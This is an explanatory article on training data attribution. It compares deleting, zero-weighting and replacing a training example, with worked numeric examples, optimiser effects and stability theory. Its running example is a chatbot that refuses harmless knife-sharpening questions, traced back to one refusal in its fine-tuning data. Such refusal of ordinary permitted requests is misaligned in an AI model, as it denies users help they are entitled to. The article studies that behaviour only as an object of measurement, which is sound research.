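# Measuring the causal effect of individual training examples by swapping versus removing them

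## What it means for one training example to cause a behaviour

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. A developer whose chatbot refuses harmless questions may want to know which training conversations produced the refusals. A researcher may suspect that a single document put a false fact into a model. Both have a causal question, and the direct way to answer it is to change the data, train a second model and compare it with the first. The experimenter can either remove the suspect example or replace it with something else. The two tests measure different effects, and the same example can look important under one and harmless under the other.

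### A training run in plain terms

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. A training example is one item of data, such as a page of text or a question with its answer. The loss measures how badly the model predicts that example, and is high when the model gives a low probability to the tokens that actually come next. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each parameter, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. Changing the parameters slightly in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

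Training programs rarely take that step for one example alone. They average the gradients over a batch of examples and then update the parameters once, by an amount that the learning rate controls. Each example therefore contributes only part of an update, and every later step builds on the resulting parameters. For example, in *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained a small language model with 124 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each run took 9,536 steps, with 256 rows of 1,024 tokens per batch, so one row made up about one part in 2.4 million of the data.

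The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three training runs of one fine-tuning configuration that differed only in their seeds. Two had average scores near 76, and the third had 68.7. If a researcher had trained one of the higher-scoring models with a certain example and the third model without it, they could easily have attributed the gap to that example.

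Developers usually train a language model in stages, and each stage uses a different kind of example. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and an example is a passage of that text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples that pair a prompt with the response the model should give. In preference training, each example is a preference pair, which is a prompt with an accepted and a rejected response, and training pushes the model towards the accepted one. In the last two stages, an experimenter can change the prompt and each response separately.

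### Two models, one of them missing

Let D be a training dataset, z one example in it, and f(D) the number the experimenter wants to explain about a model trained on D, such as its loss on one question or the share of test prompts it refuses. A developer who has trained on D can measure f(D) directly. But the claim that z caused part of f(D) is a comparison with the same measure for another model, which someone would still have to train.

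*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) describes this as a causal chain in which sources produce training data, the data determine the parameters, and the parameters produce the output. In an ordinary model, every example affects the same parameters, so nobody can remove one source's influence from the trained model. Computing the full counterfactual requires retraining from scratch and, where the output depends on random noise, running the new model with the same noise.

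There is more than one missing model to choose from. Let D∖z stand for the dataset without z, and D[z→z′] for the dataset with another example, z′, where z used to be. The two comparisons are then:

- f(D∖z) − f(D), which asks what would have happened if this example had not been there;
- f(D[z→z′]) − f(D), which asks what would have happened if this example had said something else.

The first is the leave-one-out effect. If it is negative, removing z lowers the behaviour measure, so z had been raising it. The second has a separate value for each replacement z′, so a reported value means little unless the reader knows which z′ was used.

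*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) models the result of a single run as an expected output, which depends on the data, plus noise that averages to zero over seeds. Attribution methods target the expected output. From here on, f(D) means that expected output, and a single run gives a noisy estimate of it.

The two answers can differ widely, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 prompts with responses. Of these responses, 999 are helpful answers on other subjects, and one is a refusal to tell a user how to sharpen a kitchen knife. After training, the model refuses 90 per cent of a set of test questions about knives. The company then trains a second model without the refusal, and the rate drops to 50 per cent, because the pretrained model already tended to refuse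 such questions and the other 999 examples don't correct this. For a third model, the company replaces the refusal with a helpful answer to the same prompt, and the rate drops to 5 per cent.

The leave-one-out effect is −40 points and the replacement effect is −85, and both are correct. Deletion measures how much the refusal added to a model that would have refused half the questions anyway. Replacement compares training on the refusal with training on the helpful answer, so part of the −85 comes from the helpful answer. If the company had substituted a second refusal with different wording, the replacement effect would have been near zero, while the leave-one-out effect would still have been −40.

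The arithmetic behind this is general:

f(D[z→z′]) − f(D) = [f(D∖z) − f(D)] + [f(D[z→z′]) − f(D∖z)]

The first bracket is the effect of removing z, and the second is the effect of adding z′ to a dataset that lacks z. In the knife case, the sum is −40 − 45 = −85. Two examples can have the same value in the first bracket and very different values in the second, so ranking examples by deletion may not give the same order as ranking them by replacement.

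A single study sometimes uses both interventions. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, plants false facts by replacement. For example, a training prompt about where caciocavallo cheese comes from has the response "Canada" instead of "Italy". To check whether a method has found the responsible examples, *DATE-LM* then deletes the ten that the method ranks highest for each entity, retrains the model, and counts how often the false answers remain. A lower count is good evidence that the deleted examples sustained the false answers, but it doesn't show what the model would have answered if those examples had contained the true facts.

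An example can also contribute to a behaviour even if its leave-one-out effect is near zero. If the knife refusal had appeared twice in the data, deleting one copy might have changed almost nothing, because the other would have had the same effect. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, notes that related examples generally influence a prediction as a group, and that the group's total effect can be much larger than the sum of the individual effects. An example causes a behaviour in the leave-one-out sense if it makes a difference given everything else in the dataset, which is a narrower claim than saying it contributed to the behaviour.

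### The three choices that fix the question

An estimand is the exact quantity a method is meant to estimate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that influence has no definite value until the experimenter chooses a behaviour measure, an intervention on the example, and a retraining process that turns the changed data into a changed model. The influence of z is then the average change in the behaviour measure between the original model and the changed one. For the knife refusal, the estimand could be the change in the refusal rate on 200 knife questions, averaged over five seeds, when the company replaces the refusal with a helpful answer and fine-tunes again from the same pretrained model with the same settings.

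Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement between attribution methods. Two methods may estimate the same quantity with different amounts of error, or they may estimate different quantities, in which case both can be right. Their experiments suggest that a fair part of the disagreement is of the second kind, though much of the literature explains it as error.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on science questions with worked explanations, after spoiling the answers in some examples and the explanations in others. They then tested how well several methods could find the spoiled examples, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. For the spoiled answers, methods that tracked the model's preference for the answer token scored between 0.64 and 0.94, but the same methods scored between 0.11 and 0.13 when they tracked the loss on the explanation. For the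 spoiled explanations, tracking the loss on the explanation worked better. Finding planted errors is an indirect test, since it does not measure what each example did to the model, but the size of the gap suggests that the choice of behaviour measure matters.

How much the seed matters also depends on which behaviour is measured. In the fine-tuning runs with accuracy scores of 76, 76 and 68.7, the share of the model's written reasoning in Greek, the training's target language, was 1.00 in all three. Three runs are few, but in these the language of the reasoning clearly varied less than accuracy, so an effect on language would have been easier to detect.

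To study the intervention, Li and colleagues used a much simpler model, a logistic regression that sorts small pictures of clothing. Its loss has a single lowest point, so they could compute the changed models accurately instead of estimating them. They compared removing an example with increasing its weight by various amounts. The rankings became less alike as the intervention changed, which approximation error cannot explain. They did not test replacement, so the result supports the general point but does not show how far replacement and deletion diverge in practice.

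The retraining process is the easiest of the three to overlook. An experimenter can produce the changed model by retraining from scratch, by continuing to train the finished model, or by taking a single gradient step. In the clothing experiment, five steps ranked the training examples in nearly the same order as one step did, but the ranking based on letting the model converge after a tiny change in an example's weight was almost uncorrelated with the one-step ranking.

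The measured effect of an example can also depend on when it is measured. At step 200 of their runs, Speck and Shepard put a row containing one of two 194-token passages, similar in style, into a batch. They compared models that had seen one passage with models that had seen the other in the same position. Fifty steps later, models predicted the passage they had seen better than models that had not seen it, by 0.039 nats (a unit of loss) for the first passage and 0.044 for the second, and the results agreed across all eight seeds. At the end of training they detected no difference for either passage, so measuring only the finished models would have missed the earlier effect. This is fair evidence that the first passage's effect had shrunk, but weak evidence for the second, because the smallest gap the final test could reliably detect was 0.079 nats, nearly twice the early effect.

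### How deletion became the default

Measuring influence by deletion is older than modern machine learning. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed that statisticians judge each data point by leaving it out, refitting the regression and measuring how far the estimates move. He derived a formula that calculates this for every point from the original fit, so the regression doesn't have to be run again. He tried it on American employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year that stood out most from the fitted pattern was 1956, but dropping it barely changed the estimates. The usual checks for odd data points would have missed the most influential year, 1951, which was the first full year of the Korean War.

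Nine years later, when deletion had become popular, its inventor, Cook, pointed out in *Assessment of Local Influence* (1986) that it treats a data point as either entirely sound or worthless, while an analyst may only worry that the point is somewhat less reliable than the rest. He showed two points with equal influence under deletion, one of which had much more influence than the other when its weight changed only partly. He also listed studies, going back to 1972, in which statisticians had altered the values of explanatory variables without removing any points, an early method similar to replacement.

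Influence functions, which came out of robust statistics in the 1970s, predict the effect of a very small change in one example's weight without retraining the model. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the technique to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They gave one formula for predicting the effect of removing a training point and another for predicting the effect of changing its values.

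Later work mostly took up the first question. *Datamodels* (2022) defines a "data counterfactual" as the causal effect of removing a set of examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) introduces influence functions by asking what happens to a prediction if one sample is left out, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a way to approximate the removal of a single sample. Koh and Liang had labelled their main quantity "up", for upweighting, but *Unraveling The Impact of Training Samples*, an explainer from ICLR Blogposts, prints the same formula under the label "removal". Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that most methods "take an ablation perspective", and they mark five of the seven leading methods they compare as estimates of the leave-one-out effect.

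Removal is probably the default largely because it is convenient. There is only one way to leave an example out, while a swap requires choosing among many possible replacements. Hammoudeh and Lowd say the chief strength of leave-one-out influence is that even a layperson can understand it. But the default has also made it easy to describe a swap as if it were a removal. Speck and Shepard, for example, introduce their experiment by asking what a finished model would have been if one example "had not been there", but their runs replace one row of a batch with another.

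## What deletion, zero weighting and replacement each do to a training run

Training uses batches of examples, so removing an example leaves a gap in a batch. The experimenter can choose how to handle that gap, but more often the software's default settings determine it. Most ways of handling the gap change something in the run besides the removed example.

### The gap in the batch

The original update on a batch of B examples follows the average of their gradients, (g₁ + … + g_B)/B. If the program deletes one example and leaves the rest of the batch alone, it averages B − 1 gradients instead. *DeltaGrad* (2020), a method for quickly retraining a model after data is deleted, defines retraining this way and makes no update if the batch is empty. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) did much the same in *LoRIF* when they measured deletions one at a time. They trained a small language model on 1,024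 passages in batches of eight, and each deletion cut one batch to seven without moving any later example. Even so, each deletion also changed the weight of the other seven examples in that batch, which it was not meant to test, from an eighth of the average to a seventh, an increase of about 14 per cent.

A simpler program removes the example from the list and cuts the shortened list into batches again, which moves all the later data forward by one place. With batches of four, deleting example 3 turns (1, 2, 3, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8) into (1, 2, 4, 5), (6, 7, 8, 9), and so on to the end of the epoch (one pass through the data). In pretraining, where programs commonly join documents end to end and cut the stream into rows of equal length, deleting one document also moves the cuts in all the text after it. The resulting model differs from the original partly because the document is missing and partly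 because the program has rearranged everything after it.

Deleting many examples also shortens the run. In a larger experiment, Li, Le and colleagues deleted up to a quarter of 232,585 passages and kept the number of epochs at three, which also removed up to a quarter of the update steps. When they deleted the quarter their method ranked most helpful, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 13.1 on their test passages. They point out that such comparisons with the full-data model include the effect of shorter training. Their comparison between two attribution methods avoids this problem because they deleted the same number of passages for each. Deletion can also change the learning rate schedule if that schedule depends on the total number of steps.

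Zero weighting avoids all of this rearrangement. The program multiplies the example's loss by zero, leaving the order of the data and the number of steps unchanged. But the experimenter still has to choose what to divide the batch's summed loss by. Dividing by B − 1 gives the same update as deleting the example in place, while dividing by B keeps every other example at its old weight and reduces the total weight. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019) divides by B in its definition of a run with one example "absent". *DeltaGrad* also describes training without an example but divides by B − 1, so its update for the same batch is larger by a factor of B/(B − 1), which is 14 per cent for a batch of eight and 0.4 per cent for a batch of 256.

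Replacing an example leaves the batch size, the number of steps, the schedule and the positions of all other examples unchanged. According to *Select without Fear* (2023), a theoretical paper on how training programs pick their batches, this requires the program to choose positions in the dataset independently of the data. Two datasets that differ at one position then produce batches that differ only in that entry. A program that groups examples by length, or picks the ones with the highest loss, may rearrange its batches after a swap.

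Many language-model training programs average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so replacing an example with a longer one lowers the weight of every other token. Suppose a batch holds eight responses of 100 tokens each, and the experimenter swaps one for a response of 300 tokens. The batch grows from 800 tokens to 1,000, and each token in the other seven responses loses a fifth of its weight. Using a replacement of the same length avoids this.

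The experimenter also needs to know how much text the swap replaced. Speck and Shepard inserted each short passage by replacing a whole row, so a run with a passage differed from an untouched run in the entire row. They therefore compared the two passages with each other, inside the same surrounding text.

### Five numbers

These differences are easy to see in a model with a single parameter, θ, trained on the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. The loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)², so its gradient is θ − x. Training starts at θ = 0, with a learning rate of 0.5 and all five numbers in one batch.

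On the full data, the average gradient at the start is −10, and one step takes θ to 5. Deleting the 30 changes the average gradient to −5, and the step takes θ to 2.5. Giving the 30 zero weight but keeping the old divisor changes it to −20/5 = −4, and the step takes θ to 2. The table also shows two replacements, and the final θ in each case if training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. The last column shows the results with a penalty of θ²/8 added to the average loss, a simple form of regularisation, which discourages large parameters.

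| Change to the data | θ after one step | θ at the minimum | θ at the minimum with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 30 deleted, divisor 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 30 given zero weight, divisor 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.81 |
| 30 replaced by 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 30 replaced by 10 | 3 | 6 | 4.8 |

Without the penalty, deletion and zero weighting lead to the same minimum, because dividing the loss by 4 or by 5 doesn't move its lowest point. But they approach it at different speeds. After two steps, the model has reached 3.75 with deletion and 3.2 with zero weighting. Real training runs usually stop well short of an exact minimum, so this difference can remain when training ends.

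### The swap effect as a difference between two additions

Removing z is the reverse of adding it, so the earlier formula for the replacement effect also works with additions alone. Let R stand for D∖z. The effect of adding an example x to R is

A(x) = f(R ∪ {x}) − f(R).

Adding z to R gives the original dataset, and adding z′ gives the swapped one. Subtract one addition from the other, and f(R) cancels:

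f(D) − f(D[z→z′]) = A(z) − A(z′).

The left side is the replacement effect with its sign reversed, so a positive value means z raised the behaviour measure more than z′ would have. In the knife case, A(z) is 40 points and A(z′) is −45.

Because f(R) cancels, the swap effect doesn't depend on how the program handles a missing example. In the five-number example, replacing 30 by 10 changes θ after one step from 5 to 3, a swap effect of 2. Under deletion, adding 30 raises θ by 2.5 and adding 10 raises it by 0.5. Under zero weighting, the increases are 3 and 1. The difference is 2 under both methods, even though the individual increases change. Two laboratories that handle missing examples differently could therefore get the same swap effects even if all their leave-one-out effects differed.

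The identity also implies that the two interventions rank examples in the same order if A(z′) is the same whichever example z′ displaces, because every swap effect is then A(z) minus the same constant. In practice, A(z′) varies for two reasons. The experimenter may use a different replacement for each example, for instance by rewriting each response. The same replacement can also have different effects depending on which examples remain, because a text that repeats something still in the data adds less than one that restores something missing.

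### Every removal is a hidden swap

For a single step, deleting an example from a batch of B and dividing by B − 1 has the same effect as replacing it with an example whose gradient equals the average gradient of the remaining examples, ḡ. After deletion, the update uses ḡ. After replacement, the average gradient is ((B − 1)ḡ + ḡ)/B, which is also ḡ.

Zero weighting with the old divisor gives (B − 1)ḡ/B. Replacing the example with one whose gradient is zero, from which the model has nothing to learn, would give the same result. All the interventions therefore change the average gradient by (g′ − g)/B, where g is the gradient of the original example and g′ is ḡ for deletion, zero for zero weighting, and the gradient of the new example for an open replacement.

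In the five-number model, deleting the 30 is the same as replacing it with 5, the average of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Giving it zero weight is the same as replacing it at each step with the model's current prediction, θ, because an example equal to θ has zero gradient. That replacement is 0 on the first step, 2 on the second and 3.2 on the third. For a language model, the equivalent would be a passage whose target at each position is the model's own predicted probabilities for the next token. Ordinary text has one definite token at each position, so hardly any real passage would work, and no single passage would work for a whole run because the model's predictions change.

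The choice between ḡ and zero matters more when ḡ is larger relative to the gradient of one example. Speck and Shepard report that, in one step of their runs, the average gradient of the untouched batch had a length of about 0.52, and the gradient of a row with one of their prose passages had a length of about 2.15. The effects on that update of deleting such a row and of giving it zero weight would have differed by roughly a quarter of the row's own contribution. That difference is too large to ignore when comparing examples with similar effects.

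Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, prove that, for squared loss, the influence function for removing an example actually gives the effect of replacing its target with the model's own prediction. In the five-number example, the model trained on all the data predicts 10, and the influence function for removing the 30 predicts that θ will move to 10 − (30 − 10)/5 = 6. Replacing the 30 with 10 does give 6, but removing it gives 5. A user who wants the effect of removal may therefore get the exact effect of a replacement without knowing it.

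As a result, an example the model fits perfectly receives an influence of zero. Yang and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since the example may belong to a cluster of neighbours that together shape the prediction. They argue for choosing the reference openly, which also lets an analyst ask why a model predicts one outcome instead of another. Their method changes the targets of the whole dataset, then adds up each example's effect as the targets return to their real values. They concede that a badly chosen reference gives poor attributions. A critic of replacement can fairly say that removal fixes its reference by a rule, which leaves the experimenter less room to pick a convenient one. The objection that only replacement brings in a comparison is weaker, because removal also measures influence against a reference.

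### Weight decay and optimisers with memory

With the penalty in the table, deletion and zero weighting no longer have the same minimum. Zero weighting with the old divisor gives the data loss four fifths of its usual weight but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty has relatively more effect and θ ends at 3.81 instead of 4. Replacement keeps the balance between data loss and penalty because there are still five examples.

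The same effect appears in the bounds that *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (Lee and Zhang, 2025) derives on how far a model's predictions can move when one example is removed or replaced. For a regularised loss, the bound for leaving an example out includes a term for the average sensitivity of all the others, whose weights change with the divisor. The bound for replacing it depends only on that example. The paper also considers training with one example per step, where leaving an example out removes an update, while replacing it changes the update but keeps the number of updates the same.

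Most language models train with AdamW, an optimiser that remembers earlier batches. For each parameter it keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the step, and it also shrinks the parameters a little every time, which is called weight decay. Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, compared pairs of runs that differ in one gradient and then see identical batches. If the intervention changes a gradient g by an amount ξ, the running averages change by

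- (1 − β₁)ξ for the average of gradients,
- (1 − β₂)(2gξ + ξ²) for the average of squares,

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly each average forgets. The ξ² term means that a gradient change of twice the size need not have twice the effect, and reversing the change need not reverse the effect. This matters for comparing removal with replacement, because a replacement whose gradient points the opposite way can produce a much larger ξ.

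The effect also outlasts the batch. With the common setting β₁ = 0.9, about 35 per cent of the change in the first average remains after ten more steps, even without further feedback. Liu and Li show in a simplified model that the difference between two runs can grow for a few steps before it fades. Weight decay doesn't affect this difference until the step after the intervention, because both runs enter the intervention step with the same parameters.

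The first AdamW step on the five numbers moves θ to 0.5 on the full data, after deletion, after zero weighting and after either replacement, because dividing a gradient by the root of its own square leaves only its sign. The interventions have different effects on the running averages that AdamW stores, so the parameters differ only at later steps. If every batch contains the whole dataset, the choice of divisor also makes almost no difference under AdamW, because it multiplies all the gradients by the same factor, which the division almost cancels. In ordinary training, only the batches with the missing example change size, so the factor varies between batches and doesn't cancel.

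Zero weighting an entire batch also differs from skipping it when the optimizer is AdamW, which still updates the parameters using earlier gradients and applies weight decay. With plain gradient descent, a zero gradient leaves the parameters unchanged.

The hidden swap remains hidden from any optimiser that receives only the batch gradient, because equal gradients have equal effects on it. Older attribution formulas treat the removal of an example as a small shift in the parameters, which is correct for plain gradient descent. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, explain that this shift no longer corresponds to a removal under AdamW, and they apply the change to the gradient instead. They tested both versions against real retraining with one example left out of one update. For GPT-2, a small language model, the change raised the rank correlation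 from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate they tried. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, it raised the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate, so accounting for the optimiser doesn't guarantee a good estimate. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) reports a wider gap, with a correlation above 0.99 for its own method and about 0.11 for formulas that assume plain gradient descent.

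### Choosing the replacement

Every swap effect includes A(z′) in full, so the replacement needs as much thought as the example under study. Swapping in random characters measures what z did compared with gibberish, which is useful for checking whether readable text in that place mattered at all. The usual mistake is to treat random characters as if they had no effect. When Speck and Shepard put random characters into a row, the batch gradient changed by 2.46 per cent of its length, against 2.2 per cent for each of their two prose passages, and the change pointed in a noticeably different direction.

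Replacing z with a random draw from the same source measures what z contributed beyond an ordinary example of its kind. This suits questions about the value of data, where a developer would use more data from the same source in z's place anyway. A single draw can be misleading, because half of the measured effect may come from the replacement rather than from z.

A matched text resembles the original in length, style and difficulty but differs in the property under study, so swapping it in measures the effect of that property. The usual mistake is to overlook a second property that changes with the first. Speck and Shepard matched their two prose passages closely, even in the size of the gradient change each caused. One was about Jimmie Nicol, whose name occurs four times in the training data, and the other was about the invented Gizmo Harrington, whose name never occurs. But the passage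 about Nicol was also true. Speck and Shepard had preregistered the comparison as a test of truth and later reinterpreted it as a test of whether the subject was in the data. They acknowledge that the design cannot separate the two.

A minimal edit changes only a word or two of the example. *DATE-LM*, for instance, replaces "Italy" with "Canada" in a statement about cheese. The swap measures the effect of the claim itself, because the effects of what the two versions share, including the topic, the form of the sentence and the fact that the answer is a country, largely cancel. The swap effect can therefore be small even if the model learned a great deal from the example, provided it would have learned the same things from the edited version.

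In fine-tuning, the natural replacement is often the same prompt with another response, which shows how the model would behave if the developer had answered the same request differently. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) selects 1,600 of 64,000 fine-tuning examples and compares several interventions on them, including deleting them, doubling their weight, and keeping each prompt but replacing its response with a refusal. The refusals also train the model, as the helpful answer did in the knife case. For one of the paper's two target behaviours, they come from a pool of 80 templates, so each template would appear about 20 times, and the model may learn from the repetition as well as from the refusals themselves. A refusal may also be much shorter than the answer it replaces, which brings back the problem of token counts.

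Flipping a label shows what would have happened if the example had carried the opposite label. The ratio between this effect and that of removal depends on how well the model has already learned the example, so it is a mistake to read flipping as a stronger form of removal, as people sometimes do. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier gives probability p to the correct label. In one training step, the correct example pushes the model's output towards that label with strength 1 − p, and the flipped example pushes it away with strength p. Zero weighting removes a push of 1 − p, while flipping changes the push by (1 − p) + p = 1 for any p. The change from flipping is therefore twice the change from removal at p = 0.5 and a hundred times as large at p = 0.99. As a result, examples that the model has learned well look nearly irrelevant under zero weighting but can look very important under flipping.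 The common loss for preference pairs has the same form, so the calculation also applies to exchanging the accepted and rejected responses.

If there is no reason to prefer one replacement, the experimenter can average over several. The average swap effect is A(z) minus the mean of A(z′), and with k independent draws, the uncertainty due to the choice of replacement falls in proportion to 1/√k. In the five-number model, replacing 30 by 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 after one step. Their average is 2.5, which is exactly the result of deletion. For one step of plain gradient descent, the average parameters always match those from deletion if the replacements come evenly from the rest of the batch, because their average gradient is ḡ. Over a whole training run of a neural network, the match is approximate at best, because the effects of successive steps don't simply add up.

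Each replacement needs its own training run, but an experimenter who already plans to use several seeds can pair each seed with a different replacement for little extra work. The results then vary because of both chance in training and differences between replacements. This spread is worth reporting because the average effect can be far from the effect of every individual swap. If half the replacements for the knife refusal were helpful answers, with an effect of −85 points, and half were other refusals, with an effect near zero, the average would be about −42. That is close to the leave-one-out effect of −40, even though no individual swap would have had an effect near that size.

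## What statistical theory says about replacing one example and deleting one

Researchers in learning theory and data privacy also compare a trained model with the model that a slightly different dataset would have produced. Learning theorists do this to study when a model that does well on its training data will do well on new data, and privacy researchers do it to limit what a released model reveals about any one person. Both groups had to decide whether the other dataset should have one example removed or one example replaced. Their proofs give the exact difference between the two choices in some simple cases.

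### The gap between training error and true error

A model usually predicts its training examples better than new ones. Suppose the training set D consists of n independent draws from one source, and let ℓ(x; D) be the loss that a model trained on D has on an example x. The training error is the average loss on the examples in D, and the true error is the expected loss on a fresh draw from the source. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error.

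Bousquet and Elisseeff's *Stability and Generalization* (2002) proves that the expected gap is a replacement effect. Let z be an example in D and z′ a fresh draw, and assume that the order of the data doesn't matter.

1. Every example in D has the same expected loss, so the expected training error is E[ℓ(z; D)].
2. A model trained on D[z→z′] has n training examples, all independent of z. For this model z is new, so E[ℓ(z; D[z→z′])] is the expected true error.
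3. Subtracting the first from the second gives

expected gap = E[ℓ(z; D[z→z′]) − ℓ(z; D)].

The right side is the expected rise in the loss on z when a fresh draw replaces z. The identity is exact and holds for any loss with a finite average. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) prove a version that averages over all n positions, which covers training methods that depend on the order of the examples, as language-model training does.

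For deletion, only the second step changes. A model trained on D∖z hasn't seen z either, but it has n − 1 training examples, so E[ℓ(z; D∖z)] is the expected true error of a model trained on a smaller dataset. Therefore

E[ℓ(z; D∖z) − ℓ(z; D)] = expected gap + (true error with n − 1 examples − true error with n examples).

The term in brackets is how much worse a model does when it is trained on one fewer example. Memorisation scores compare predictions of an example by models trained with and without it. They include a similar effect if the two groups of models are trained on datasets of different sizes.

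The sample mean is an easy case to check. Suppose the examples are numbers from a source with variance 1, the "model" is the average of n = 10 of them, and the loss is the squared distance from that average. A new number has an expected loss of 1 + 1/10 = 1.1, because the average differs slightly from the true mean. A number in the dataset has an expected loss of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, because it has pulled the average towards itself. The gap is 0.2. If that number is deleted, the average of the other nine has an expected loss on it of 1 + 1/9, or about 1.111, so the loss rises by about 0.211. The extra 0.011 comes from averaging nine numbers instead of ten.

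In this model, the gap is 2/n and the extra loss from training on one fewer example is 1/(n(n − 1)), which shrinks much faster as n grows. With 1,000 examples, the gap is 0.002 and the extra loss is about a millionth. So, at least in a model this simple, deleting an example from a large dataset has almost the same average effect on that example's own loss as replacing it with a random draw.

### Stability under deletion and under replacement

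A training method is stable if changing one example hardly changes the resulting model. Bousquet and Elisseeff define uniform stability, the strongest of their versions, by deletion. A method has uniform stability β if deleting any example from any dataset changes the loss on any test example by at most β. Some of the theorems they rely on compare datasets of the same size, so they also need a bound for replacing an example z with another example z′. Removing z changes the loss by at most β, and adding z′ to the remaining examples changes it by at most β again, so the swap changes it by at most 2β.

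The same factor of two applies to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by a vote among its k closest training examples. Deleting one of the n training examples at random can change the vote only if that example was among the k closest. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that, by symmetry, the probability of this is at most k/n. A swap can also change the vote by putting a new example among the k closest, which doubles the bound to 2k/n. With k = 5 and 1,000 training examples, the bounds are 0.5 per cent for deletion and 1 per cent for a random swap.

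Bousquet and Elisseeff show that β falls in proportion to 1/n for a broad class of methods that penalise complexity. In this calculation, they drop the deleted example's loss but still divide the total by n, so they are giving the example zero weight. They also warn that their approach doesn't suit methods that only minimise the training error, so it doesn't guarantee that one example has little effect on a large neural network.

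Stability under replacement doesn't guarantee stability under deletion. For example, a contrived training program could ignore the content of its data and return one fixed model if the number of examples is even and a completely different one if it is odd. Swapping an example would never change the model, but deleting one always would. Programs that set the number of steps or the learning rate schedule from the size of the dataset have a mild form of the same problem.

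Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the two kinds of stability "in general incomparable". Their leave-one-out definitions cover the loss only on the deleted example, so they don't allow the step from β to 2β, which needs a bound on every test example. A preliminary version of their paper used deletion, but they switched to replacement, which gave them a stronger theorem. They prove that a problem is learnable exactly when some method is stable under replacement and also comes close to the minimum training error. Learnable means that some method approaches the lowest achievable error as the data grow, whatever the source of the data. The proof requires the number of examples to stay constant. With deletion, they could prove the result only for a much weaker, averaged kind of stability, and they leave open whether a stronger version holds.

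Deletion has its own advantage when a method minimises the training error exactly, because deleting an example z then can't lower the loss on z. If it did, the model trained without z would fit z better than the original model does and the remaining examples at least as well, so the original would not have minimised the training error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this fact to prove that such a method is leave-one-out stable for every source of data if and only if it reaches the lowest achievable error for every source.

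Unlike a deletion, a swap can either raise or lower the loss on the removed example. In the five-number model, replacing the 30 with 100 moves the minimum from 10 to 24, which is closer to 30, so the loss on the removed number falls from 200 to 18. Deleting the 30 moves the minimum to 5 and raises that loss to 312.5. A fall in an example's own loss after deletion is therefore a reason to suspect noise or training that stopped short of the minimum, whereas a fall after a swap may be a real effect of the swap.

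### How much variance comes from single examples

If a developer had collected a different dataset from the same source, the behaviour measure would have come out somewhat differently. Replacement can show how much of this variation single examples could account for. The tool is the Efron–Stein inequality, named after the statisticians Bradley Efron and Charles Stein, which Bousquet and Elisseeff quote in a form that Steele published in 1986:

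Var f(D) ≤ ½ Σᵢ E[(f(D) − f(D[zᵢ→zᵢ′]))²].

The sum runs over all n examples, and each zᵢ′ is a new draw. Since f(D) is an average over seeds, using single runs with different seeds instead would add noise to all n terms, and the total noise could be much larger than the true sum.

Each term, including its factor of ½, is the variance that comes from redrawing example i alone. With all the other examples held fixed, f(D) and f(D[zᵢ→zᵢ′]) are two independent draws of the same quantity, and half the expected squared difference between two such draws equals their variance. For the mean of ten numbers with variance 1, replacing one number changes the mean by (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)/10, and the expected square of this change is 0.02. Half of that, summed over the ten numbers, is 0.1, which is exactly the variance of the mean.

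When examples interact, the sum is larger than the variance. Suppose that two examples are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the behaviour measure is 1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Its variance is 1. Redrawing either example alone also produces a variance of 1, so the sum is 2, because it includes the interaction once for each example. The terms therefore can't be read as shares of the variance. A small sum shows that the result depends little on which examples the developer drew, but a large sum doesn't prove that it depends heavily on them.

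Squared deletion effects also give an upper bound on the variance, but they include an extra term. With the other examples fixed, f(D∖zᵢ) is a constant, so the expected squared deletion effect is the variance of f(D) from redrawing zᵢ plus the square of the average effect of adding an example. For the mean of ten numbers, the squared deletion effects add up to 0.111 on average, compared with a variance of 0.1. The difference can be much larger. If every additional example raised a score by one point regardless of its content, the choice of examples would contribute no variance and replacement would correctly give zero, but each squared deletion effect would be 1.

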